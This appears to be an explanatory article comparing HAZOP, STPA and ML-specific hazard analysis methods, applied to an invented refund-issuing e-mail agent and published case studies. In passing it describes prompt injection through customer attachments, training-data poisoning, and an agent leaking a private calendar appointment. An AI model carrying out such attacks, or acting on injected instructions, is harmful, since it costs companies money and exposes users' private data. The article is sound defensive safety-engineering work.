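# Generic and machine-learning-specific hazard analysis methods compared on the same systems

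## What hazard analysis does, and what makes a method generic or specific to machine learning

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Military engineers had methods for it by the 1940s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), and it became a standard part of building nuclear power plants and passenger planes. Analysts have recently applied it to software that contains machine learning (ML), where behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Some use older methods that aren't specific to any technology: the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of attack. Others use methods built or adapted for ML. It isn't obvious that the newer methods find more, or that anything extra they find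 justifies the analyst's time. The best way to find out is to apply both kinds to the same system and compare the results.

Terms vary between fields, so a few are defined here. A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a theft or unfair treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. Its designers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. A hazard must also be a state worth preventing. An aircraft in flight may crash, but flight is not considered a hazard because preventing it would defeat the aircraft's purpose.

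A failure mode is a way a component or process step can go wrong, such as a valve sticking or a data set carrying the wrong labels. Hazards can also arise without any failure mode, and an analyst who lists only broken parts might miss them. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also give false signals when the legs unfold. Engineers knew this, but it was missing from the software requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

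A threat is a way an attacker could cause a loss. An unsafe control action, a term from STPA, is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. "Finding" here means any single item that a method produces, whichever of these terms applies to it.

### Harm with an attacker and without one

Safety analysis covers harm that can happen without an attacker, while security analysis, which its practitioners usually call threat modelling, covers harm that somebody intends. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling is the wrong main tool for harms that an AI system itself causes. A safety analysis can include threats as one kind of hazard,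 but a list of attacks would not naturally include a medical chatbot giving bad advice to an honest patient.

Analyses of normal use and analyses of attacks often identify the same hazard. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists risks in normal use in one table and risks from attacks in another, and misjudgement appears in both. A fact-checking system may pass a false claim as true because its language model generated false information, or because someone kept rewording the claim until the system accepted it. The false claim spreads in both cases, but the analyst looks for a different cause in each.

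There is also a gap between generic and machine-learning-specific methods. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, points out that STRIDE covers people who act without permission but offers little on those who misuse the permission they have. Beyer is writing about administrators and payment approvers, but an AI agent with the power to spend money seems to fall into the same gap.

### The three parts of a method

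Every hazard analysis method has a model of the system, a set of prompts that the analyst applies to that model, and a rule for recording the answers. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes threat modelling as diagramming the system, identifying threats with a structured list, and then ranking them.

The model is often a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that move between them. STPA uses a diagram of who or what controls what. The prompts may be guidewords such as NO, MORE or LATE, or the six types of attack that STRIDE names. The recording rule specifies what an entry must contain and whether it gets a score. Leveson and Thomas say each hazard should name the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it leads to, and they advise listing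 only about seven to ten hazards. Beyer notes that STRIDE has no built-in way to rank threats.

A method is generic when its prompts name no technology and an analyst can apply them to any system. It is ML-specific when its prompts, its system model or its list of threats were written for machine learning. One such part is enough, so the label covers very different methods.

Yajima and colleagues kept the ordinary data-flow diagram and changed the prompts. At each element and boundary, they applied 32 guide words of their own instead of STRIDE's six. Many of the new words, such as defamation, have more to do with fact-checking than with ML. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, kept the six attack categories but applied them to the assets of an ML project, such as labelled data and trained models. Their method, STRIDE-AI, also redefines the security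 properties behind the categories. Confidentiality, for instance, becomes a limit on what somebody can infer about one training record by observing the trained model's behaviour. They score threats with DREAD, a generic scheme that they concede is subjective.

Rismani and colleagues kept the steps of STPA almost unchanged. Their version, PHASE, directs the analyst to published lists of AI harms when choosing losses, so that these can include loss of privacy or creativity as well as injury. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds only one category to the prompts, for attacks specific to AI agents, but it also has AI models read the diagram. A method's name doesn't reliably show what has been changed. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's *STRIDE-AI* (2026) presents a separate framework under a name that Mauri and Damiani had already used for theirs.

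If an ML-specific method finds something new in a comparison, the reason may be its diagram, its prompts or its recording rule. Readers can't tell which if the trial changed all three at once.

### Pipelines, agents and an invented example

An ML pipeline is the series of steps that turns data into a working model. A team collects and cleans data, trains a model, evaluates it on data it has not seen, and deploys it. Mauri and Damiani add a maintenance stage, because the data a model receives in use change over time and someone has to monitor the model and retrain it. Problems can begin in the early stages. An attacker can alter training data well before there is a finished product. A careless team can also prepare the whole data set before setting aside the test portion, which can leak information about the test data into training and make the model look better than it is.

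An agent is a model, usually a language model, inside a program that gives it tools (such as search, database queries or payments), some memory of earlier exchanges, and permission to take actions with effects outside the conversation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses a simple case, an assistant that recommends hiking trails and looks up facts in a trail database. The paper treats the language model as an unreliable component because it may ignore instructions or make things up. If the assistant had a payment tool instead of the database, the same errors could cost money.

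The following invented example suits all the methods. A company buys a language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old support tickets. The resulting e-mail agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up their records, writes replies that go out without review, and issues refunds of up to €100. A member of staff approves larger refunds.

| Part | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Outside party | Sends mail, receives replies and refunds |
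| Approver | Outside party | Accepts or rejects refunds above €100 |
| Model supplier | Outside party | Sells the base language model |
| Fine-tuning and testing | Process | Trains the base model on tickets and evaluates the result |
| Language model | Process | Turns a text into a draft reply or a tool call |
| Agent program | Process | Ordinary code that assembles the text, runs tool calls and sends replies |
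| Refund service | Process | Ordinary code that pays, or passes the request to the approver |
| Ticket archive | Data store | Old mail with the replies that staff gave |
| Customer records | Data store | Orders, addresses, past refunds |
| Case notes | Data store | The agent's memory of earlier exchanges |

The data flows are these:

1. Ticket archive to fine-tuning: old mail and replies.
2. Model supplier to fine-tuning: the base model.
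3. Fine-tuning to language model: the tested version.
4. Customer to agent program: mail and attachments.
5. Customer records to agent program: the sender's record.
6. Case notes to agent program and back: summaries of the case.
7. Agent program to language model: the company's instructions, the mail, the record and the notes, as one text.
8. Language model to agent program: a draft reply or a tool call.
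9. Agent program to customer: the reply.
10. Agent program to refund service: an order number and an amount.
11. Refund service to approver and back: large requests, and the decision.
12. Refund service to customer: the money.
13. Agent program to ticket archive: closed cases, which will help to train the next version.

Real systems of this sort are bigger. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied one that processes customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. They counted 10 processes (3 of which use language models), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

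Suppose the invented company pays refunds it does not owe. The loss is the missing money, and analysts could record four different findings about it. The first is the hazard that the system pays out on claims no order supports. An analyst looking for failure modes might write that the record look-up returns another customer's order. One looking for threats might write that a customer hides instructions to the model in an attachment, an attack called prompt injection. One using STPA would list a refund command given when no refund is due.

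### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

HAZOP starts from what a part of the system should do and has the analyst imagine departures from it. This presumes that somebody has said what the part should do. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) sets out a standard account of what that involves, which goes back to Zave and Jackson. Requirements ($R$) are what stakeholders want to be true. Domain assumptions ($D$) are statements about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The specification ($S$) lays down what the machine must do. The design is sound if

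$$D, S \models R$$

or in words, if the requirements follow from the assumptions and the specification together.

For the e-mail agent, $R$ might be that only customers with a valid claim get money. The refund service has an ordinary $S$: pay up to €100 and pass on anything larger. The language model has no comparable $S$. Its behaviour comes from the base model and the ticket archive, and it depends on an unstated $D$, that future mail will resemble past tickets. If staff used to refund whoever complained loudest, the model may have learned to do the same. Khlaaf writes that the design of an ML model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Rismani and colleagues met the same limit when deciding where the system under analysis ends. Developers control the data and the architecture but not what the model learns from them, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model leaves out much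 of what anyone can control.

How much harm this does depends on the method. Khlaaf rejects FMEA for ML because it was developed for hardware, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, and keeps failing until someone changes the design. This objection seems right about failure rates, but it is less convincing when FMEA is used simply to list what could go wrong, as Mauri and Damiani do for data sets and models. Khlaaf's other objection, that FMEA examines parts and so misses problems that arise between them, still stands.

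STPA seems better suited because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe. Rismani and colleagues needed only a few adaptations to apply it to a sepsis warning for premature infants, an automatic insulin doser and text-to-image tools. However, they were evaluating their own adaptation and did not compare it with another method.

Some of the specification is missing out of habit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many teams have abandoned requirements work because they believe ML is an entirely new kind of software. The invented company could write down when a refund is due. But a full specification would not be enough, because, as the paper also points out, checking each component against its own specification does not show how the components interact. The refund service could keep every payment under €100, as specified, while the agent settles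 one bogus €600 claim in seven instalments.

### Four questions for a comparison

A comparison of two methods on one system must include how many findings each produced, how many were new, how severe they were, and how much effort each method took.

The number of findings is the easiest measure to report and probably the easiest to misread. Hong and colleagues merged an initial 1,159 hazards for their trail assistant into 50, which is still several times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend. A finding can be new relative to another method or to the team. A unique finding is a valid one that the other method in the comparison did not produce. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues measured newness to the team by asking seven developers whether each method had raised threats they would otherwise have missed. This kind of newness can be high even when two methods produce the same findings.

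Severity matters because ten new findings about slow replies may be less important than one about refunds. A full risk rating also needs a likelihood, but Khlaaf considers estimating failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem, so most rankings depend on the analysts' judgement. Effort means the hours people spend on the analysis, including drawing the model and removing duplicates. A language model helped Hong and colleagues produce their 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under two dollars, but a person still had to supervise the merging.

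## HAZOP: guidewords applied to a machine learning pipeline

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. In 1963, a team of three at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries met three days a week for four months to review the plans for a phenol factory. They began by asking what the alternatives were to each part of the design. Later they switched to asking how the plant might deviate from the design, and this question became the basis of the method. Other industries have since adopted HAZOP, and the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for it, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes worked examples on train protection, emergency planning and the procedure for sounding a horn in a train yard.

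HAZOP is not specific to chemicals. It may suit ML pipelines better than it suits most software, because data pass through a series of stages much as material passes through a plant.

### How a study works

A HAZOP takes place in meetings. The study leader should know this kind of system but should not have helped design it. A recorder keeps the minutes, a designer explains how the system should work, and someone who operates it explains what happens in practice. Maintainers and outside specialists may join them, and one common recommendation is at least five people. For the e-mail agent, the company might invite the engineer who wrote the agent program, the person who fine-tuned the model, a member of the support staff and the refund approver, with a leader from another department.

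The team first divides the system into nodes, which are parts small enough that people can agree on what each one is for. A node in a plant might be a length of pipe. The team then writes down the node's design intent, such as carrying 100 litres of cold water a minute to a reactor, and lists the parameters that matter, such as flow and temperature. (The IEC standard calls parameters "properties", which Primatech's *comparison of hazop application guide*, from a process-safety consultancy, treats as the same thing.)

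Next, the team applies each guideword to each parameter. The usual guidewords are NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS (something extra happens), PART OF (only some of the intent happens), REVERSE (the opposite happens) and OTHER THAN (something else happens instead). Others, such as EARLY and LATE, concern time and order. NO flow could mean the pump has stopped. REVERSE flow could mean the reactor's contents are entering the water supply. The team skips pairs that make no sense, such as REVERSE temperature.

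For each realistic deviation, the recorder notes the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The team then decides whether those safeguards are enough. If they aren't, the team assigns someone a follow-up task.

The IEC standard describes guidewords as a way to stimulate the participants' imagination, and recommends HAZOP as an addition to established codes of practice, not a replacement for them. The participants still have to supply knowledge of the system. With LESS flow, for example, the team will identify a filter that clogs every winter only if someone in the room knows about it.

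### Five rows for the e-mail agent

Two of the agent's data flows serve as nodes. Flow 1 takes old mail and staff replies from the ticket archive to fine-tuning. Its intent might be to supply correct replies to the kinds of mail the agent will receive. Flow 10 takes refund requests from the agent program to the refund service. Its intent might be to send one request for each valid claim, with the customer's own order number and the amount owed.

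| Node, parameter and guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow 1, range of products: LESS | The archive has no tickets about a new product line | The company launched the line last month | The agent applies the old returns policy to new products | Testing before release, but on tickets from the same archive |
| Flow 1, source of replies: AS WELL AS | The archive contains the agent's replies as well as those of staff | Flow 13 returns closed cases to the archive | The next version learns from the mistakes of this one | None |
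| Flow 10, request: NO | The agent promises a refund but sends no request | The model writes a reply when it should call the refund tool | The customer waits for money that never comes | The customer can complain, but the agent reads the complaint |
| Flow 10, amount: MORE | The request exceeds what the customer paid | The model takes the figure from the customer's e-mail instead of the order | The company overpays | The approver, but only above €100 |
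| Flow 10, order number: OTHER THAN | The order belongs to somebody else | The sender quotes another person's order number | The refund goes to someone who is owed nothing | None |

The last two rows point to simple remedies. Before passing on a request, the agent program can check that the order belongs to the sender and that the amount is no higher than the payment. An advantage of HAZOP for an ML system is that the team can find and block a deviation at the edge of a component without understanding why the component produced it.

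The training-data rows depend more on what the team knows. The test before release will not reveal the missing product line, because the test tickets come from the archive that lacks it, so somebody has to remember that the product line was launched.

### Guidewords for a statistical behaviour

The guidewords are easy to apply to flow 10, where each request is a discrete event and the right amount is a number. They are harder to apply to the language model. Its designers don't expect every decision to be right, so one bad decision isn't clearly a deviation from their intent. The team needs to state the intent as a rate over many e-mails, for example that the agent should approve no more than 1% of invalid claims, and reinterpret the guidewords accordingly.

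| Guideword | One refund request | Refund decisions over many e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No request goes out | The model never approves one type of valid claim |
| MORE | The amount is too high | The model approves more than 1% of invalid claims |
| PART OF | The request lacks an order number | The model keeps to 1% overall but not for e-mails in Polish |
| AS WELL AS | A second request goes out | An angry tone affects the decision as well as the evidence |
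| REVERSE | The service charges the customer instead of paying | Better evidence makes approval less likely |
| OTHER THAN | The request names the wrong order | The model has learned a different rule, such as approving long e-mails |
| LATE | The request goes out after the deadline | The model keeps to 1% at release but not a year later |

Analysts need only a number to compare with when they apply the guideword MORE. PART OF, OTHER THAN and LATE take more interpretation, but they help analysts find some of the best-known problems in ML: poor performance on small groups, rules that fit the training data by accident, and drift, where performance changes as real-world conditions diverge from that data.

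The PART OF row is worth working through. Suppose that 2% of invalid claims arrive in Polish and that the model approves 20% of those, but only 0.6% of the rest. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.006 \approx 0.01$$

so the model meets its target while approving one in five invalid claims in Polish. The guideword prompts the team to look for a group like this, but it doesn't suggest which group.

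Some analysts have chosen new guidewords instead of reinterpreting the old ones. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, drew up a HAZOP worksheet for a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Its guidewords are Misinterpretation, Bias Amplification, Overconfidence, Drift and Generalisation Failure. In one row, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits something. In another, it fails to detect dark objects because the training data contained too few of them.

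These guidewords are easier for an engineer who is new to ML, but they work differently from the standard ones. MORE is a logical operation that a team can apply to anything, whereas Bias Amplification is the name of a known problem. Overconfidence is arguably just MORE applied to the model's confidence, the parameter Chambers pairs it with. A list of known problems will help a team remember them but may be less help in finding others. The worksheet doesn't show whether this happens, because it is conceptual and Chambers did not apply the standard guidewords to the same vehicle. Molloy (2022) also adapts HAZOP to ML, for the perception systems of autonomous machines. It gives reasons for choosing particular sets of guidewords and demonstrates the method with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

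No HAZOP study of a language model or a language-model agent seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so the readings in the table above are untested. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the risk-management strategies that could apply to systems built on language models. The guide words that Yajima and colleagues wrote for fact-checking come closer to such a study, but many of them name a harm instead of a departure from an intended function. *Stories and Computing* says that Ethical HAZOP, a variant for finding ethical hazards in public-facing robots, could also be applied to an AI without a body. The gap may exist partly because researchers have focused on other methods; Hong and colleagues name FMEA and STPA as the safety methods that researchers have recently brought to ML. Researchers have also tested language models as HAZOP analysts, with poor results so far.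 In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that the models produced made sense.

### HILLS: a HAZOP at three levels

HILLS, the most developed adaptation of HAZOP to ML, changes the system model as well as the guidewords. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) present it as a method for physical machines with ML components in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They argue that HAZOP suits relatively simple systems but often works poorly on complex ones, so HILLS divides the machine into three levels and applies HAZOP to each.

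The system level covers users, hardware and the data moving between components, and its analysis is close to an ordinary HAZOP. The ML-lifecycle level mainly covers the steps that produce and deploy the model, such as collecting and labelling data. The inner-ML level covers the model's structure. The analyst treats each layer as a node if the model has up to five layers, and otherwise groups the layers into blocks by function.

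Qi and colleagues kept some guidewords and changed their meaning. LESS, which in a chemical plant could mean too little of an additive, now means too little data, and PART OF means an incomplete definition or setting. They also added five words:

- WRONG, for a wrong setting or data value.
- INVALID, for data that may conflict with another component.
- INCOMPLETE, for incomplete data values.
- PERTURBED, for data that an outside attacker has altered.
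- INCAPABLE, for data that nobody can label.

PERTURBED departs most from HAZOP because it adds attackers to a method normally used for safety. Some of the others are weaker. INCOMPLETE overlaps with the new meaning of PART OF, and WRONG gives an analyst little direction because it could describe nearly any fault.

The test case was an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks itself. Its camera feeds an object detector called YOLO, and the vehicle uses the detections to work out its position and plan a path. The analysis had 11 nodes: three at the system level, six at the ML-lifecycle level and two inside the model.

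At the system level, the analysts applied the guideword NO to the flow from the camera and identified an erratic trajectory as a hazard, because a vehicle that takes no action drifts with the current. One remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound. The analysts also identified misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but could not find all the remedies at this level because some depend on how the team trained the detector.

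The ML-lifecycle level supplied some of that detail. When the analysts applied the guideword WRONG to labelling, they identified low prediction accuracy and traced it to mistakes by the people who label images. They also identified data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data during collection, and suggested checking where the data came from. Qi and colleagues call a safety problem at this level a latent hazard, because a bad label can't cause a collision until it affects the vehicle.

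Inside the model, they found that a badly set pooling layer, which condenses an image as it passes through, could discard information the detector needs. They also found that training in too-large steps could cause "dying ReLU", where parts of the network get stuck at an output of zero and stop learning. Other rows concerned too few layers or an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch a layer examines at once).

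These are real faults, but an ML engineer would probably look for most of them anyway. The published rows list consequences such as "wrong outputs" but don't specify which outputs would endanger the vehicle. The study allows a rough comparison with ordinary HAZOP, because its system-level analysis largely follows the standard method and the lower levels produced causes and remedies that the system-level analysis had not. But the same people designed the method and carried out the analysis at every level, and they did not count how many of the extra findings were valid or important.

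The inner level also seems hard to apply to the e-mail agent. An engineer can say roughly what the blocks of an image detector are for, but few people could state a design intent for the middle layers of a large language model, and the guidewords can't be applied without one. Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so HILLS lets a team that has dealt with every hazard there skip the model's interior.

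They had the most trouble connecting the levels. They first treated a shared guideword as a sign of a possible causal link, for example between NO action at the system level and NO localisation at the ML-lifecycle level. They concede that choosing guidewords is subjective and that two analysts may describe one cause with different words, so the approach works only when the words match. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these links. It traces system-level hazards down to problems in training, but its rule for shared guidewords makes the higher-level deviation a possible cause of the lower-level one.

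Their other approach was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probabilities depend on its causes. An analyst could use one to estimate how much a remedy in training reduces a threat to the finished model. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experts and knowledge of the system. Qi and colleagues describe using such networks in practice as an open challenge.

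### Hazard analysis of training data

A team can also analyse a data set on its own, before having a model or even any data. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Carter, Chan and colleagues propose this for aircraft and other safety-critical uses. They argue that most checks on data sets count how often each attribute occurs without considering how dangerous its absence would be. A data set might have thousands of clear daytime images and none with glare from a wet runway, but a count would not show which matters more.

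They suggest FMEA as one way to do the analysis, but their example table comes from CV-HAZOP, a HAZOP of computer vision by Zendel and colleagues. Each of the 1,469 entries in CV-HAZOP gives a location in the vision system, a guideword, a consequence and a risk. A team would check whether its data set covers the serious entries. It could fill a gap with synthetic data or add a safety requirement elsewhere in the system, and it would report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

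The timing is the most useful part of the proposal. Carter and colleagues place the analysis before data collection, so it determines what the team collects. The company with the e-mail agent could first list difficult refund cases, such as an order the customer has already partly returned, then check whether the archive contains any. If it looked only at the archive, it would have no reason to notice what was missing. However, Carter and colleagues present the idea to start a discussion and do not test whether a data set built this way produces a safer model.

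In a related change, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, added INSUFFICIENT to the HAZOP guidewords in its data guidance, along with a "Goldilocks" property for data that should be neither too big nor too small. It made these changes to deal with problems in messaging, but INSUFFICIENT seems useful for training data too. LESS covers the case where a team has less data than it intended, while INSUFFICIENT also covers the case where the team collected the planned amount but that amount was too small.

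### Unclear intent, many nodes and effects between them

According to Qi and colleagues, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only through deviations from the design intent. If the intent itself is wrong, the method can miss the harm. Suppose the company's refund policy requires a printed receipt, which online customers never receive. The agent could treat thousands of people unfairly by applying this policy exactly as intended.

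When the intent is merely unclear, stating it for the whole system may help. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance for self-driving cars, Hawkins looks for deviations in the vehicle's behaviour and combines them with the situations in which they might occur. People can usually say what a car should do at a junction, even if they can't say what a layer of its vision model should do. However, a whole-system analysis is less helpful for finding the faulty component.

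ML also makes it harder to keep an analysis up to date. A HAZOP needs a settled design, but the company will retrain its model on new tickets, and its customers' habits will change even if the model stays the same. Chambers warns that reassessing periodically, or even after a trigger, can miss risks that change over time.

The number of nodes is a simpler problem. The e-mail agent has 13 data flows. With four parameters per flow and seven guidewords, the team would consider 364 combinations, which would take about 12 hours of meetings at two minutes each. The larger e-mail system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 27 flows and would need about 25 hours at the same rate. HILLS makes each level easier to handle, but it adds nodes for training and for the model's interior, so it probably increases the total.

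Examining one node at a time also makes it easy to miss problems between nodes. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a self-driving bus, notes that traditional HAZOP leaves it unclear how a risk in one module affects later modules. A team may underrate a hazard that no later module will catch, or spend time on one that a later module would correct. The study addresses this by including the order of operations and the operating conditions in the analysis.

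The missing refund request shows how this could happen in the e-mail agent. A polite reply that promises a refund looks normal on flow 9, and having no request looks normal on flow 10 because most e-mails don't need a refund. Somebody would notice the problem only by considering both flows for the same customer.

Qi and colleagues chose HAZOP partly because they consider it easier to carry out than STPA and clearer to communicate, a view they base on an earlier comparison of methods for automatic emergency brakes. They attribute this to the way HAZOP breaks a system down by function. The e-mail example gives their view some support, because a refund approver who knows nothing about ML could read the row about the wrong order number and correct a mistake in it. The same person would learn little from a row about kernel sizes, so HILLS seems to lose some of this advantage as it moves further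 into the model.

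## STPA: unsafe commands in the control loops around a model

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design, so it may find nothing wrong with a system whose parts all behave as intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from the car ferries that serve the islands off the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every parked car on a ferry does. Although nothing had broken, nobody could drive the rental cars off in port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

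STPA is meant to catch problems like this one as well as broken parts. It rests on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, whereas engineers had traditionally studied each part of a system separately and combined the results. The traditional approach works if parts behave the same way alone as they do in the whole and don't influence each other through feedback. In STAMP, a system is safe while something keeps it within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when control is inadequate. A broken part is one way to lose control, but so is a missing instruction or a misleading sensor. Leveson and Thomas also count training, management and regulation as forms of control, so an analyst can put a company's staff in the same diagram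 as its software.

### The four steps

In the first step, the analysts list the losses and the hazards that lead to them. They reverse each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they keep a minimum distance. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components at this stage, because a team that lists "brake failure" as a hazard has already narrowed its search to the brakes.

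The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller (a person, a team or a program) sends commands down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that anyone will obey it. Every controller has some way of choosing commands. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls and can be wrong. In 2012 a Tupolev landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit an embankment.

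In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not give the command.
2. The controller gives it in the wrong situation, or in the wrong amount or direction.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. An analyst can still miss unsafe control actions, because the types don't supply the situations in which a command is unsafe. Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the situation and the hazard. The situation has to be the actual one, not what the controller believes it to be. "The agent refunds a claim that it wrongly classes as valid" mixes an unsafe control action with its cause, the wrong classification, which belongs in the next step. Analysts also list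 an unsafe control action even when a safeguard would normally catch it, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. Its way of choosing commands may be faulty, or its process model may be wrong because feedback was late, missing, false or misread. Other scenarios explain why a correct command might not take effect. To cover security, the analysts also consider at each point whether an attacker could have caused the problem.

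### The refund command

The e-mail agent example uses two losses: the company loses money it does not owe (L-1), and customers lose money the company owes them (L-2). The hazards are that the company pays invalid claims (H-1, which leads to L-1) and that it leaves valid claims unpaid (H-2, which leads to L-2).

The staff who fine-tune and test the language model are at the top of the control structure. The agent, meaning the model and the agent program together, is below them and commands the refund service, which pays the customer. The approver also controls the refund service, but only for requests above €100.

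Drawing the control loops exposes a flaw before any command is analysed. The agent sends refund requests along flow 10, but none of the 13 flows carries a reply back to it, and nothing updates the list of past refunds in the customer records. The agent therefore gets no feedback on whether the payments it orders were made. The approver also gets no information about refunds of €100 or less.

The table takes the command "issue refund" through the four types.

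| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent issues no refund when the customer has a valid claim | H-2 |
| Given | The agent issues a refund when the customer has no valid claim | H-1 |
| Given | The agent issues a refund when the company has already paid the same claim | H-1 |
| Given, wrong amount | The agent refunds more than the customer paid | H-1 |
| Given, wrong amount | The agent refunds less than the company owes | H-2 |
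| Wrong time | The agent issues a refund before the customer has returned the goods | H-1 |
| Wrong time | The agent issues a refund after the legal deadline | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable to a single payment | None |

Duration would matter if the company credited a customer's account every month until it repaired a fault. The agent could stop the credits before the repair or continue them after it. An analyst who treated starting and stopping the credits as separate commands would record the same problems as commands given at the wrong time.

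The repeat refund is a good example of a loss scenario. On Monday a customer returns a €90 lamp, the agent issues a refund and the refund service pays it. The bank takes three days to transfer the money. On Wednesday the customer writes to ask where it is. The agent program assembles the usual text for the language model. The customer's record shows no refund, because nothing has updated it, and the case notes mention only the return. The model issues a second refund. The assembled text makes up much of the language model's process model, and it is out of date even though every component did what its designers intended.

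The resulting constraint is that the agent must not issue a refund for a claim the company has already paid. Adding this to the model's instructions would do little, because the model has no information about past payments. A better solution would be for the refund service to keep a total for each order, refuse any request that takes the total above the price, and report each payment to the customer records. If the service also compared the total with the €100 limit, it would send the first section's bogus €600 claim to the approver at the second instalment. The same checks would stop a dishonest customer who sent Wednesday's e-mail on purpose.

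A HAZOP team could also have found the second request, using the guideword AS WELL AS. STPA's advantage here is in finding the cause, because its fourth step leads the analyst to look for missing feedback.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, identify losses for a similar agent and derive rules that software can enforce. Their agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and e-mails the other people affected. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease during a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment to colleagues, with no attacker involved. One rule forbids any call to the e-mail tool that includes data that should be kept from the recipient. Another requires an e-mail to every attendee after each change to an event. They want software outside the language model to check each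 tool call, so that safety doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

A rule about order would also help when the e-mail agent promises a refund but never requests it, a failure that HAZOP can easily miss. The agent program could wait to send the customer a confirmation until it has sent the refund request.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules on a formal model of the agent rather than a running agent. The program Alloy quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when no rules applied, but found none within the lengths it searched when the rules did apply. This guarantee depends on private data being labelled correctly. The published analysis also goes straight from losses to harmful behaviour, without a control diagram or the four types of unsafe control action. The example is therefore better evidence for starting from losses than for the rest of STPA.

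### Standard STPA on machine-learning systems

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that many American doctors and pharmacists must check before supplying certain drugs, including opioids. By their count, 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) use ML to calculate the scores. The team had five ML researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a real scoring system, so they worked from user manuals, legal references and studies of similar models. They merged more than thirty losses into five groups, one of which covered patients whom the system pushes into crime or unsafe treatment.

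The main finding was that the states wanted to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses, but the developers trained the model to reduce diversion, in which people sell or misuse prescription drugs. A doctor who turns away a patient with a high score may reduce diversion but also drive that patient to more dangerous drugs. The control structure showed that a doctor might do this because the programme also adds up the scores of each doctor's patients, which puts pressure on the doctor to refuse people who need pain relief. This harm can occur even if the model calculates every score correctly.

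Jatho and colleagues stress that they found the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, while earlier researchers needed substantial work to identify it. This is weak evidence that STPA is faster, because the mismatch was already known and the team used earlier research on these scores. They also point out that diversion fell and overdose deaths rose as states adopted the programmes, but those trends don't show that the scores caused any deaths. Some of their most striking figures came from outside the analysis, such as Kilby's finding, in tests of a similar model, that only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of scores were true positives.

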